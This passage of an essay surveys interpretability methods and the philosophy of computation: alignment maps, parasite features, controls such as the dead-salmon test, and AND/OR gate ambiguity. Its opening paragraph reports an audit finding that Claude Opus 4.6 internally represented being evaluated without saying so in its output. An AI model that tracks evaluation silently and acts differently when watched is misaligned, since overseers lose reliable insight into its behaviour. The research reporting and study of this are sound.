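One newer method replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention it, and other methods supported the finding. The analyst doesn't have to choose a number of features, but words are discrete units too. Training also rewards only accurate rebuilding, so a description can make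 that possible without accurately describing the model's reasoning.

The J++ lens, a tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers, involves more visible choices. It groups activations into clusters, fits a separate map to each, gives little weight to clusters that produce poor readings, and filters out spurious words (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the previous version, but the analyst still decides what counts as a poor reading.

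Other researchers want to go back to analyzing the network's own neurons. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons in language models are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time.

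An important advantage of neurons is that the architecture fixes them, so no one has to choose a dictionary size or a seed for a second network. But Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. An analyst who wants to say where the model stores that fact still has to decide which neurons to group together and which contributions are small enough to ignore.

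## Conditions that rule out contrived maps

If every algorithm for a task can be mapped onto every network that solves it, an analyst needs some further reason to prefer one map to another. Philosophers and interpretability researchers have proposed several conditions for choosing. Some restrict the map itself, requiring it to have natural states, have a short description, or be linear. Others test the map on cases where it ought to fail or on behaviour nobody has observed yet. Ideally, a condition would exclude contrived maps, keep sound ones, and give the same result no matter who applied it.

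### Natural states

*Implementation as Resemblance* (2020) lists conditions that philosophers have added to the bare idea of a mapping. One, which it attributes to Matthias Scheutz, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Tyler Millhouse, is that the map may use only suitably natural or simple physical states. Putnam's map fails this condition because the rock's states in s1, s3, s5 and s7 have nothing in common except that the rock passed through them in alternate minutes. The map from the 2025 theorem also fails. It lets a pattern of activations stand for the pair (8, 2) only because that pattern gives the required output and was still unused.

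"Natural" is hard to define. Chalmers saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states, and Sprevak's example of electric charge shows that even a state that physicists accept can be a long disjunction. They accept charge because objects with the same charge respond alike to an electric field, however their particles are arranged. By the same standard, an analyst could call a group of activation patterns natural if the rest of the network responds to them alike. In the hand-built equality network, the patterns (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3) differ in both units, but the next layer uses only the sum of the two activations, so nothing later depends on which pattern occurred.

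Geiger and colleagues seem to mean something similar when they favour vehicles "native to how the system works". Naturalness in this sense is close to lumpability, and the network determines it. *Computation in Context* also holds that there can be non-arbitrary reasons to prefer one labelling of a system's states over another.

A natural state can still be irrelevant to what a model does. Sutter, Yao and colleagues imagine a copy of a language model with one extra neuron, whose activation is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A single neuron is about as natural a state as a network has, but this neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's behavior.

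*Implementation as Resemblance* itself takes another approach and adds physical detail to the machine. A Turing machine, on this account, is a blueprint for a device with a tape and a head that scans, writes and moves. If C is the set of features in the blueprint and P is the set of features the system has, the degree of resemblance is

|C ∩ P| − |C − P| − |P − C|

A system's resemblance to a machine's blueprint is the number of features they share, minus the number found only in the blueprint, minus the number found only in the system. A rock has no head or tape, so it resembles a Turing machine very little.

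But the analyst has to decide which features to count. Suppose the blueprint specifies four features, and the system has three of them plus two others. Subtracting the one missing feature and the two extra ones gives a score of 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. If the analyst dismisses the extra features as irrelevant, the score rises to 2. The account also sets no minimum score. It could help settle whether a network contains a stack, since a stack has parts that one can look for. It helps much less with the claim that some activations play the role of the variable B1, because the equality algorithm doesn't specify what B1 should be like physically.

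### Short descriptions

In *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, Millhouse (2019) proposes ranking rival interpretations of a system by simplicity. An interpretation consists of a map from the system's states to the machine's states and a map from the machine's inputs to interventions on the system, and it must respect the machine's counterfactuals. Millhouse measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the interpretation.

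This counts heavily against maps that amount to lookup tables, because they grow with the number of inputs, while a rotation stays the same size. The theorem's map had to handle 240 mixed pairs with 16 inputs, and it would have to handle 999,000 with 1,000 inputs.

The usual objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could define a language in which a single symbol stands for Putnam's map. The invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered independently in the 1960s, limits how much this matters. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

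|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

K_U(x) and K_V(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs that output x in languages U and V. They differ by at most a constant because a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on x.

Suppose c is 1,000 bits. If a contrived map is 2,500 bits longer than its rival in one language, it is at least 500 bits longer in the other. If it is only 1,500 bits longer, it can be the shorter map in the other language. The theorem therefore answers the objection when the difference is large, such as when the contrived map needs a lookup table for a very long list of inputs. For a small task, a critic can always find a language that favours the contrived map. One can reply that nobody programs in such a language, but then the criterion depends on which languages are natural.

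The theorem's map may have a short description after all. A program can follow the procedure in the proof, trying activation patterns in a fixed order until an unused one makes the network give the required answer. For a finite task, this program is short, and its length barely grows with the number of inputs. But the program has to run the network, so it is short only if the chosen measure of length doesn't count the network's own description. Counting running time as well as length would help rule out the map. With 1,000 inputs, the procedure needs on the order of a million runs of the network, while a rotation needs one matrix multiplication.

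Chalmers's tape meets a simplicity condition more easily. The tape only records its inputs, but a very short program, "count the 1s and see if the total is even", is enough to describe it as a parity automaton.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use substitutes. They had already debated how to measure complexity for *probes*, small models that learn to predict some property from a network's activations. One proposal was to compare probes by description length, the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs more examples to predict well has a longer description length. Sutter and colleagues say the debate never settled how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and that the same problem applies to alignment maps.

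There are two better reasons than taste to prefer a simple algorithm. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that people and neural networks learn in ways that favour compression, so a short description may well be close to what a network has learned. They also imagine a network that follows the equality circuit except on one pair of objects, which it wrongly treats as the same. An algorithm that included this exception would fit the network perfectly. The plain circuit fits slightly worse but explains more, since it lets us attribute the wrong answer to the network misrepresenting that pair.

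### The case for linear maps

Most researchers who search for variables by intervention allow only linear maps, usually rotations. The main argument for this restriction is that a typical layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives. If a variable lies along one direction, the next layer can pick it up with a single set of weights. If the network stores the variable nonlinearly, later layers have to do further computation before they can use it. A linear map also can't compare two objects by itself, which the reversible networks in the 2025 experiments had probably learned to do.

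The restriction excludes the theorem's map and the eight-layer maps that worked on untrained language models. It also has a long record of apparent success. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear methods to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, game playing and syntax. But they point out that these studies all relied on the assumption that any variables present would be linear, so the results can't show that the assumption is correct.

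The argument from architecture is also limited because it concerns only the next layer. A model with thirty layers remaining could use them to decode a variable stored in some other form. The small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in the length of a vector are evidently able to decode it.

Whether a representation is linear can also depend on which variable the analyst probes for. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style model on the moves of Othello games and needed a non-linear probe to recover the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe worked on the same model if it predicted whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. A piece's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is black. A linear probe can read each fact separately but can't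 combine them to get the colour.

Researchers disagree about how common non-linear representations are. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, while Sutter, Yao and colleagues see growing evidence of non-linear encoding, including work on how language models use trigonometry to add. They may disagree partly about what counts as non-linear. If a model arranges numbers around a circle, a linear map can isolate the plane of the circle, but a number's position on the circle is an angle, which isn't a linear function of the activations.

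### Parasite features

Linear maps can also pass the intervention test by combining two unrelated quantities. For example, in the language model with the extra gender neuron, let g be that neuron's activation and let n be a second quantity that determines the verb. The model writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. "The man" gives g = −1 and "the woman" gives g = 1, but both give n = −1 because both subjects are singular.

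Suppose an analyst wants to show that gender controls the verb, with masculine subjects taking "is" and feminine subjects taking "are". The analyst describes each state by g and n − g instead of g and n, a linear change that loses no information.

1. "The man" becomes (−1, 0).
2. Swapping in the first coordinate of "the woman" gives (1, 0).
3. To convert back, g is now 1 and n − g is 0, so n is 1.
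4. The model writes "are", as the analyst's algorithm predicts.

The gender neuron still has no effect on the model. The verb changed because the analyst kept n − g fixed, so changing g also changed n. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*, which combines a direction that separates inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

They prove that an invertible linear map can do this under three conditions:

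- Some direction separates the two classes of input, with every input more than a distance M from the midpoint on its own side.
- Another direction steers the output. Activations beyond T on this direction give one output, and activations beyond −T give the other.
- The two directions are not parallel, and gap / spread > (reach + T) / 2M.

The *gap* is the smallest distance between any state and a steering threshold. The *reach* is the furthest any state lies along the steering direction. The *spread* is the largest difference, along the separating direction, between two inputs of the same class.

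The map multiplies the difference between the two inputs by some factor and pushes the activations that far along the steering direction. Inputs from different classes differ by more than 2M, and the push must move even the furthest state across, so the factor must be at least (reach + T) / 2M. Inputs from the same class can differ by as much as the spread, and the resulting push must not change the output, so the factor must be less than gap / spread. The inequality ensures that some factor satisfies both limits.

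A rotation can't magnify a difference, and it has to read and write along the same direction, so the conditions for rotations are stricter. For example, M must exceed reach + T, which requires the inputs to be very well separated, but parasite features are still possible.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues then looked for them in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best swap of a subject's gender multiplied the odds of the intended verb form over the other by about 17, compared with about 8 for a rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did at least as well as the more flexible maps, multiplying the odds by about 13, compared with about 12 for the flexible maps.

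Nobody would mistake gender for a cause of verb number, and anyone can check that the unmodified model writes "the woman is". The second case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible and the model does the task well. Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right, and a hypothesis from an earlier benchmark is that the model uses a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, copying the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't make this change reliably, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

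Three checks suggest that the maps had not found a real carry variable. With the same method, the researchers could make the carry signal change the answer by any whole number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. When they deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, although a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part. They also moved inputs to points across the plane of those two dimensions and recorded the outputs. Additions with and without a carry formed two separate clusters, but both lay in a region where the answer didn't change. In a comparison case of ordinary subject–verb agreement, singular and plural sentences lay in separate regions with different outputs.

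The first check shows that the carry test would have given a high score whether or not the model carried ones in this way. It doesn't show that the model has no carry variable, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the model might store one non-linearly. Their definition also requires the two directions to be causally independent, a term they don't define formally. They suggest that one sign of independence is that the two features are conceptually unrelated. That is easy to judge for gender and verb number, but carrying affects the tens digit, so there the evidence has to come from the checks.

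### Controls

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and that researchers should treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it against systems that can't contain the mechanism.

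*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) applied a similar idea to methods that highlight the parts of an image a classifier relies on. One test compares a method's explanations of the same images for two models, one trained on the correct labels and the other on shuffled labels. If the explanations don't change, the method can't be explaining anything that depends on the connection between images and labels.

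In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced *control tasks* for probes. Suppose a probe learns to predict each word's part of speech from a network's activations. In the control task, the analyst gives every word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The network has never learned those labels, so any success comes from the probe memorising them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 95% on the control is weaker evidence that the activations encode part of speech than one that scores 92% and 60%.

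*The Dead Salmons* turns such comparisons into a statistical test. The analyst applies the whole method to the trained network, repeats it on B copies with random weights, and ranks the trained network's score among theirs. If it beats them all, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), or just under 0.05 for 20 copies. Controls that need less compute include randomising a single block of the network, rotating one layer's activations at random, shuffling the labels, or using an earlier checkpoint from training. When the paper applied its test to probing, some findings disappeared and other effects shrank substantially.

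The reversible networks scored perfectly on Pythia but would fail such a test. The linear maps, which scored well only after training, would do much better.

Aswal and colleagues show how a well-chosen control can overturn a specific claim. Coconut is a method that trains a model to reason in continuous vectors instead of written steps, feeding each vector back in to produce the next. Its developers had found signs that the vectors explored several paths through a graph at once, as in a breadth-first search. Aswal and colleagues trained a second model on the same curriculum but replaced the feedback with fixed, learned tokens, and it showed the same pattern. When they kept the feedback but changed the curriculum, the pattern reversed. Removing the vectors altogether lowered Coconut's accuracy on this task only from 98.0% to 97.8%. On arithmetic, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, so the vectors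 mattered there.

A map can fail a control and still be correct. The clusters in Kolen's untrained networks, for example, were real even though training hadn't created them.

Some controls will also miss some contrived maps. Comparison with a model that has random weights might not expose a parasite feature, because a trained model is more likely to have the neat clusters and steering directions that such a feature needs. Trying to make the carry signal add other numbers works better, since it is in effect a control task on the trained model itself. The analyst must therefore choose a control that fits the mistake they are worried about. *The Dead Salmons* accepts that researchers can also choose the question, the permitted explanations and the measure of error so that their favourite explanation scores best. It asks them to report those choices, so that readers can tell which parts of a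 result are assumptions.

### Predicting what the network will do next

Geiger and colleagues count even contrived maps as implementations, but they hold explanations to a higher standard. They think a good explanation should help predict what the network will do on untried inputs and after further training.

Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces show the same relation. If the child compares the items within each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work for a pair of arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. If it fails, the original explanation was too broad, and the child's internal state for "same" meant at most "same face" or "same shape".

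Jing Huang and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2025. According to Geiger and colleagues, Huang's team used only linear maps to locate the variables of an algorithm, then used those variables to help predict how a model would behave on altered versions of the task. If the task is to say whether a price falls between two numbers, for example, the altered version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Roughly, a model succeeded when it correctly matched the new input to the algorithm it already used. Other prediction methods can fail in such cases.

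The theorem's map can't be used to make predictions of this kind. It assigns B1 a value by looking up the input, so the value is always correct, even when the network is about to make a mistake. With a sound map, the analyst reads the value from the activations, so it can be wrong, and a wrong value is a reason to expect a wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues call something a representation only if such errors are possible.

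Further training could provide another test. Suppose an analyst claims that a network uses the same machinery to compare both pairs of objects. If the claim is right, training the network to treat two shades of blue as the same in the first pair should make it treat them as the same in the second pair too. A map that only matches existing activations to an algorithm's values gives no reason to expect this.

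Learned maps are harder to rule out than the map in the proof. As the reversible networks showed, a learned map can pass a test on held-out data even when the underlying model is random, and fail only when the names are new. An ordinary held-out test is too weak because its inputs are too similar to the training data.

Testing a map on new words doesn't always rule out a contrived one either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map to make the topic of a sentence control its sentiment, so that entertainment counted as positive and food as negative. They trained it on words such as "movie" and "meal" and tested it on others, such as "concert" and "breakfast". Swapping the model's activations according to the map still made the intended sentiment about 37 times more likely relative to the other. But this tests only what the model does when someone swaps its activations. Without a swap, the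 model should call a terrible concert negative, while the topic algorithm predicts positive.

The analyst still chooses which new cases to try and how different to make them. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to vary with the kind of system and task, and accept that good explanations depend partly on the goals of the people who want them. But once the analyst has made a prediction, the network's behaviour determines whether it was correct.

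### Two maps for one small model

We can compare all five conditions using the model with the gender neuron, plus a second inert neuron, t, which is −1 for sentences about sport and +1 for sentences about cooking. If the analyst's sentences have only two subjects, "the man" and "the women", then g and n are either both −1 or both +1, so "the verb follows number" and "the verb follows gender" both always give the right answer.

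The number map uses n as its variable and keeps g and t fixed. The gender map uses g as its variable and keeps n − g and t fixed. If we swap "the women" into "the man", the number map sets n to 1. The gender map sets g to 1, which also makes n equal to 1, so the model writes "are" under both maps. Swapping in the other direction gives "is" under both, so both maps have an IIA of 100%.

| Condition | Number map | Gender map |
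|---|---|---|
| Natural states | A swap changes n alone | A swap changes g and n together |
| Simplicity | Picks out one quantity | Needs one extra coefficient |
| Linearity | Linear | Linear |
| Control: use t as the variable instead | Swapping t alone never changes the verb | Swapping t with n − t fixed also changes the verb |
| Prediction for "the woman" | "is", which is correct | "are", which is wrong |

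Linearity doesn't distinguish the maps, and they differ by only one coefficient, which is so small a difference that a change of coding language could erase it. Naturalness favours the number map, but only because this model keeps number separate from everything else. If we mixed g, t and n with a rotation and adjusted the later weights to compensate, the model would behave exactly as before, but a swap under either map would change several units at once. The control and the prediction would still distinguish the maps, but the prediction requires a singular feminine or plural masculine subject, and the analyst's original sentences contain neither.

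## Where several descriptions fit the same causal facts

Even after an analyst has used controls and predictions to rule out maps like the gender map, several descriptions may still be correct for every input and every intervention. A simple electronic gate shows how this happens.

### One gate, two functions

*Computation in Context* describes a gate with two inputs and one output. Each wire carries 5 or 0 volts, and the output is 5 volts only when both inputs are. To call this a logic gate, someone has to say which voltage stands for 1.

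| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | High read as 1 | Low read as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 5, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 0, 5 | 0 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If high means 1, this is an AND gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If low means 1, it is an OR gate, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. The table covers every combination of inputs, and both readings predict every output, so no intervention can distinguish them. Engineers today usually read high as 1, but some early electronic computers used the reverse.

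The two readings of this gate differ only in their labels. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) describes a gate whose readings also divide the voltages differently. Its wires carry low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6) or high (7–10) voltages. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. It is an AND gate if only high counts as 1, and an OR gate if medium does too.

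Both partitions are lumpable, since the cells of the inputs always determine the cell of the output. But under the AND reading the output indicates whether both inputs are above 6 volts, while under the OR reading it indicates whether at least one is above 3 volts. Both partitions stay fixed and work for every input, unlike Putnam's map, which had to be drawn after the run.

Larger devices can have the same ambiguity. Adding two binary digits takes an AND gate for the carry and an XOR gate for the other digit of the sum. An XOR gate gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. Shagrir builds a device from three-level gates that is this adder under one way of dividing the levels into 0 and 1, and a pair of OR gates under another. He says one can do the same for an automaton of any size, but he doesn't claim that most physical systems allow this. Whether trained networks do is an empirical question.

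### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then searched for explanations in two ways.

The first search tested every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that got every answer right. The next step was to try to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate by splitting its range of activations in two. Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations, not counting readings that merely swapped 0 and 1.

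The second search started from two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates, and looked for neurons that could act as each gate under interchange interventions. Both algorithms reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and together they fit the network in 159 different ways.

Another network they trained on XOR shows where some of the readings come from. One of its circuits has 24 readings. If the analyst sets the cutoff for the first neuron's activation close to zero, the neuron separates "both inputs are 1" from everything else, and if the cutoff is 0.32, it separates out "both inputs are 0" instead. The neuron evidently has three levels, like Shagrir's gate, depending on whether none, one or both of the inputs are 1. The second neuron also has three. Half of the 24 readings use the lower cutoff for the first neuron and the upper cutoff for the second, and the other half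 do the reverse. The description "each neuron roughly counts the 1s" would cover both halves.

Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR on this network, and only four had a mapping that passed the intervention tests. One of the four computes "not both" and "at least one" and returns true if both hold. Another computes "both" and "neither" and returns true if neither holds. These two use the same cuts with the labels swapped, so at least part of the remaining disagreement is only about labels.

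The count of 85 circuits also overstates the number of rival mechanisms. To pass the test, a part of the network only has to give the right answers after the rest has been removed. If a network has spare routes from input to output, each route can pass alone, even though all of them affect the output when the whole network runs. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require analysts to show that any component they leave out makes no causal difference.

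As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one, and a single extra node is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation.

Training a network to compute more gates at once reduced the counts, up to about four gates, so fewer explanations may fit a network that does more. But these networks all had only two inputs, so an explanation had to fit very few cases. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers. They couldn't search the earlier layers, so they don't know whether the whole network contains that many.

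### When two descriptions count as the same

These counts depend on how different two explanations must be to count as rivals. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. By this standard, the AND and OR readings of the two-voltage gate are equivalent if the labels may be swapped, because every device that fits one reading fits the other. The two readings of the three-level gate, with their cuts fixed, are not equivalent. If we changed the gate so that one low input made the output low, the AND reading would still hold but the OR reading would fail.

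Sun and Toneva use this idea to test whether two networks share an interpretation, without having to say what it is:

1. Make a variant of the first network by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task.
2. Check whether the first network's activations are closer to the variant's than to the second network's. Activations are close if a linear map can turn each set into the other.
3. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat with new variants.

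If the networks share an interpretation, a variant should be the closer of the two about half the time, which gives a congruity score of 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

They tried this on six hand-built transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two use counting. With 100 variants of each, networks that shared an interpretation scored high. The four sorting methods averaged 0.43 as a group, while the average between sorting and counting methods was 0.01. The score therefore reflects degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

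They then compared language models on sentences such as "John gave the drink to", where the model has to supply the other person's name. Scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. This fits earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

However, Sun and Toneva have to know which parts of a language model belong to the circuit before they can make variants of the model, and the XOR networks show that there may be many candidates. They also define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because leaving the level out gave pathological results. Their method can show that two networks work alike at that level, but the analyst still has to choose the level.

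A theorem in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* assumes that each concept has its own block of coordinates and that researchers intervene on whole blocks. Under these assumptions, every causal abstraction built on the blocks survives if an analyst re-describes the inside of a block with any invertible function. The abstractions also survive if the analyst moves coordinates to new positions and updates the record of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other invertible change breaks at least one abstraction, though it may leave a particular one intact.

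A description that mixes two blocks can make a concept harder to read and to set. Suppose X1 and X2 are binary and each represents one concept. An analyst keeps X2 but replaces X1 with Y1, which is 1 when X1 and X2 differ and 0 when they match. To set X1 to 0, the analyst now has to copy the current value of X2 into Y1 instead of fixing one variable at one value. Reading the first concept also takes both Y1 and X2.

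This helps with SAE features that differ between training runs. If two runs find different axes for the same plane, and the plane as a whole represents one concept, the concept has the same causal role in both. But the theorem assumes the blocks are known, and in a trained network researchers have to find them.

### What could settle the choice

Philosophers have proposed several kinds of fact that could decide between AND and OR. Gualtiero Piccinini appeals to the mechanism's function. As Ma and Kanai report, he agrees that the labels 0 and 1 are arbitrary, but holds that how a mechanism processes voltages determines which voltages belong together. If more than one grouping still fits, he looks at what the device is connected to. Suppose the three-level gate drives a robot arm that moves only when the output is high. Low and medium outputs then have the same effect, which favours AND.

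This account is attractive because anyone can test it by intervention without knowing what the voltages mean. Shagrir objects that it may only postpone the choice. If a medium output moves the arm a little, someone has to decide whether that counts as movement. Counting it gives OR, and not counting it gives AND.

On the functional account, the right way to discretize a neural network's activation would depend on what later layers do with it. A researcher could force the activation to values across its range and see how the output changes. A sharp jump in the output would be a good reason to put the cut there. If the output changed smoothly, the network's function would give no reason to prefer any particular cut.

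Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoid choosing between AND and OR by identifying the computation with a finer structure. On their view, the gate computes a three-valued function, and AND and OR are simplifications of it. This is hard to fault as a description of one device, but it makes comparing devices difficult. Shagrir imagines a batch of sensors that all do their job by computing AND. If some turned out to have a third voltage level, Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo would have to say those sensors compute something different. Coelho Mollo accepts this because the extra level lets a device do more. Dewhurst admits that the view, taken to the extreme, might mean no two systems ever compute the same thing.

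The parity networks that van Rossem and Saxe trained kept many states that could have merged, and another training run would probably leave a different set. If every such difference counted, two networks that both track odd and even perfectly would be running different computations, which would be a serious drawback for interpretability.

Shagrir argues that representational content determines which function the gate computes, and Mark Sprevak and Michael Rescorla have given versions of the same argument. If low voltage stands for apples, and medium and high both stand for oranges, the gate computes OR. If low and medium both stand for apples, and high stands for oranges, it computes AND. The function depends only on which voltages have the same content, so it would be the same if they stood for green and red instead of apples and oranges.

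Shagrir's best case is one where what the outputs represent suggests a different computation from what they cause. Medium and high outputs both stand for oranges, but the arm moves only when the output is high. To explain how the device sorts fruit, we need the OR description, even though the output's effect on the arm fits AND better. Shagrir adds that scientists often use computations to explain tasks defined by what the system represents, such as detecting edges in an image. But he accepts that AND might explain the arm's movements, so the example also supports the weaker conclusion that the right description depends on what we want to explain.

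Rescorla adds that two physically identical machines can compute different numerical functions if the communities that use them read numerals differently. For example, a device that writes a 0 at the end of a numeral doubles the number for people who use binary and multiplies it by ten for people who use decimal.

The main drawback of the semantic account is that we need to know what the states represent before we can say what the system computes. We usually know this for a calculator, but for a neural network it is often what researchers are trying to find out. They would need evidence about what the states represent that doesn't come from the proposed algorithm. If an analyst calls a cell "orange" because the OR reading looked natural, the label can't count as evidence for OR.

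In 2014, Horsman and colleagues made the user central to their account of computation. As Ma and Kanai describe it, computing means using a physical system to model something abstract, by encoding a problem into the system's states and decoding the result. The gate computes AND for someone who encodes 1 as a high voltage and reads the output the same way. The account matches how people use computers, and under it the user's labels determine what the system computes.

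This account fits the inside of a neural network less well. People encode and decode a language model's input and output text, but ordinary users never encode anything into its hidden layers. The user of a hidden variable would normally be the researcher who reads it with a probe or changes it through an alignment map. The account would then require a full description of that probe or map, and the claim would be about the network and the map together. This would describe well the reversible maps that had probably themselves learned to compare objects.

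In *Computation in Context*, André Curtis-Trudel compares computing with counting. Following the logician Gottlob Frege, he points out that the number of things in a pile of playing cards depends on what we count. It is 52 if we count cards and one if we count packs, but nobody concludes that counting is trivial, because the question "how many cards?" has only one answer. Similarly, what a system computes depends on a *labelling scheme*, which groups the system's physical states and assigns values to the groups. Once we fix the scheme, we can discover whether the system computes AND.

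This explains how AND and OR can both be correct without making either claim empty. Curtis-Trudel doubts there is an informative general rule for choosing a scheme. He relies instead on engineering goals, on what scientists already know about the system, and on how well each scheme predicts new cases. He also accepts that researchers who use different schemes may talk past each other. An interpretability researcher who followed him would state the scheme before running the test and keep it fixed. Otherwise, the researcher could choose a scheme afterward that made the prediction correct, whatever the result.

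Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, allows any mapping to count as implementation, so even a bucket of water implements a program for human thought. He argues this is a problem only for people who believe implementing the right program is enough to produce a mind. The bucket doesn't do anything that such a program would help explain, so a scientist can ignore the mapping.

Schweizer thinks the restrictions on a useful mapping come from the explanation we want. If we describe a vending machine as an automaton, the inputs should be real coins, the outputs real cans, and the internal states those that lead from coin to can. For a neural network, he would similarly ask for a mapping that follows the causal path from input to output and predicts the outputs and the internal states along the way.

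On Schweizer's view, we learn almost nothing from the claim that a system implements an algorithm. He also doubts that the requirements of an explanation will always narrow the possible mappings to one. He thinks there is no deeper fact about whether a system "really" implements an algorithm, and that even the division into discrete states is a convention. Interpretability researchers could accept much of this. Geiger and colleagues already count contrived mappings as implementations and require more of an explanation. But Schweizer's view gives no answer to a researcher who wants to know which of two algorithms a network uses when both predict equally well.

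### Whether an observer is always needed

A 2026 dispute concerned whether these choices make computation itself depend on an observer. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Alexander Lerchner argues that people mistake a computational description for a property of the physical system itself. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, agree and extend the criticism to accounts like Piccinini's that tie computation to physical mechanisms. They point out that someone still has to decide which states count as the same, where the system ends, and how its states map to the computation. Knowing the mechanism narrows these choices, but in their view the physical facts alone don't determine them.

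Ma and Kanai reply that partitions can be wrong about a system, while labels can't. Lerchner's side could answer that listing the allowed interventions already means choosing an alphabet. Ma and Kanai respond that such a list can also be wrong, because the interventions may not have the predicted effects.

They also argue that once someone has fixed the partition, the interventions and a criterion, the system determines the right level of detail. One criterion is effective information, which measures how well interventions on a system's states distinguish the states that follow. But they concede that the system doesn't determine the partition, and that different criteria can select different levels.

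The three-level gate supports part of each position. It gives a medium output for one high and one low input however the voltages are labelled, so its causal structure doesn't depend on an observer. An analyst who cut the inputs at 3 volts and the output at 6 would also be wrong to call it an AND gate, because two medium inputs would count as 1s but give a 0. Ma and Kanai have this kind of failure in mind. But their test can't distinguish between using 3 volts throughout and using 6 volts throughout, because every prediction succeeds under both. Bishop and Nasuto are therefore right that the physical facts allow more than one description, but it doesn't follow that the analyst's choice creates what the gate does. The output is above 6 volts only when both inputs are, regardless of who describes the gate, although the claim that it computes AND is incomplete until someone specifies the cut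 and the labels.
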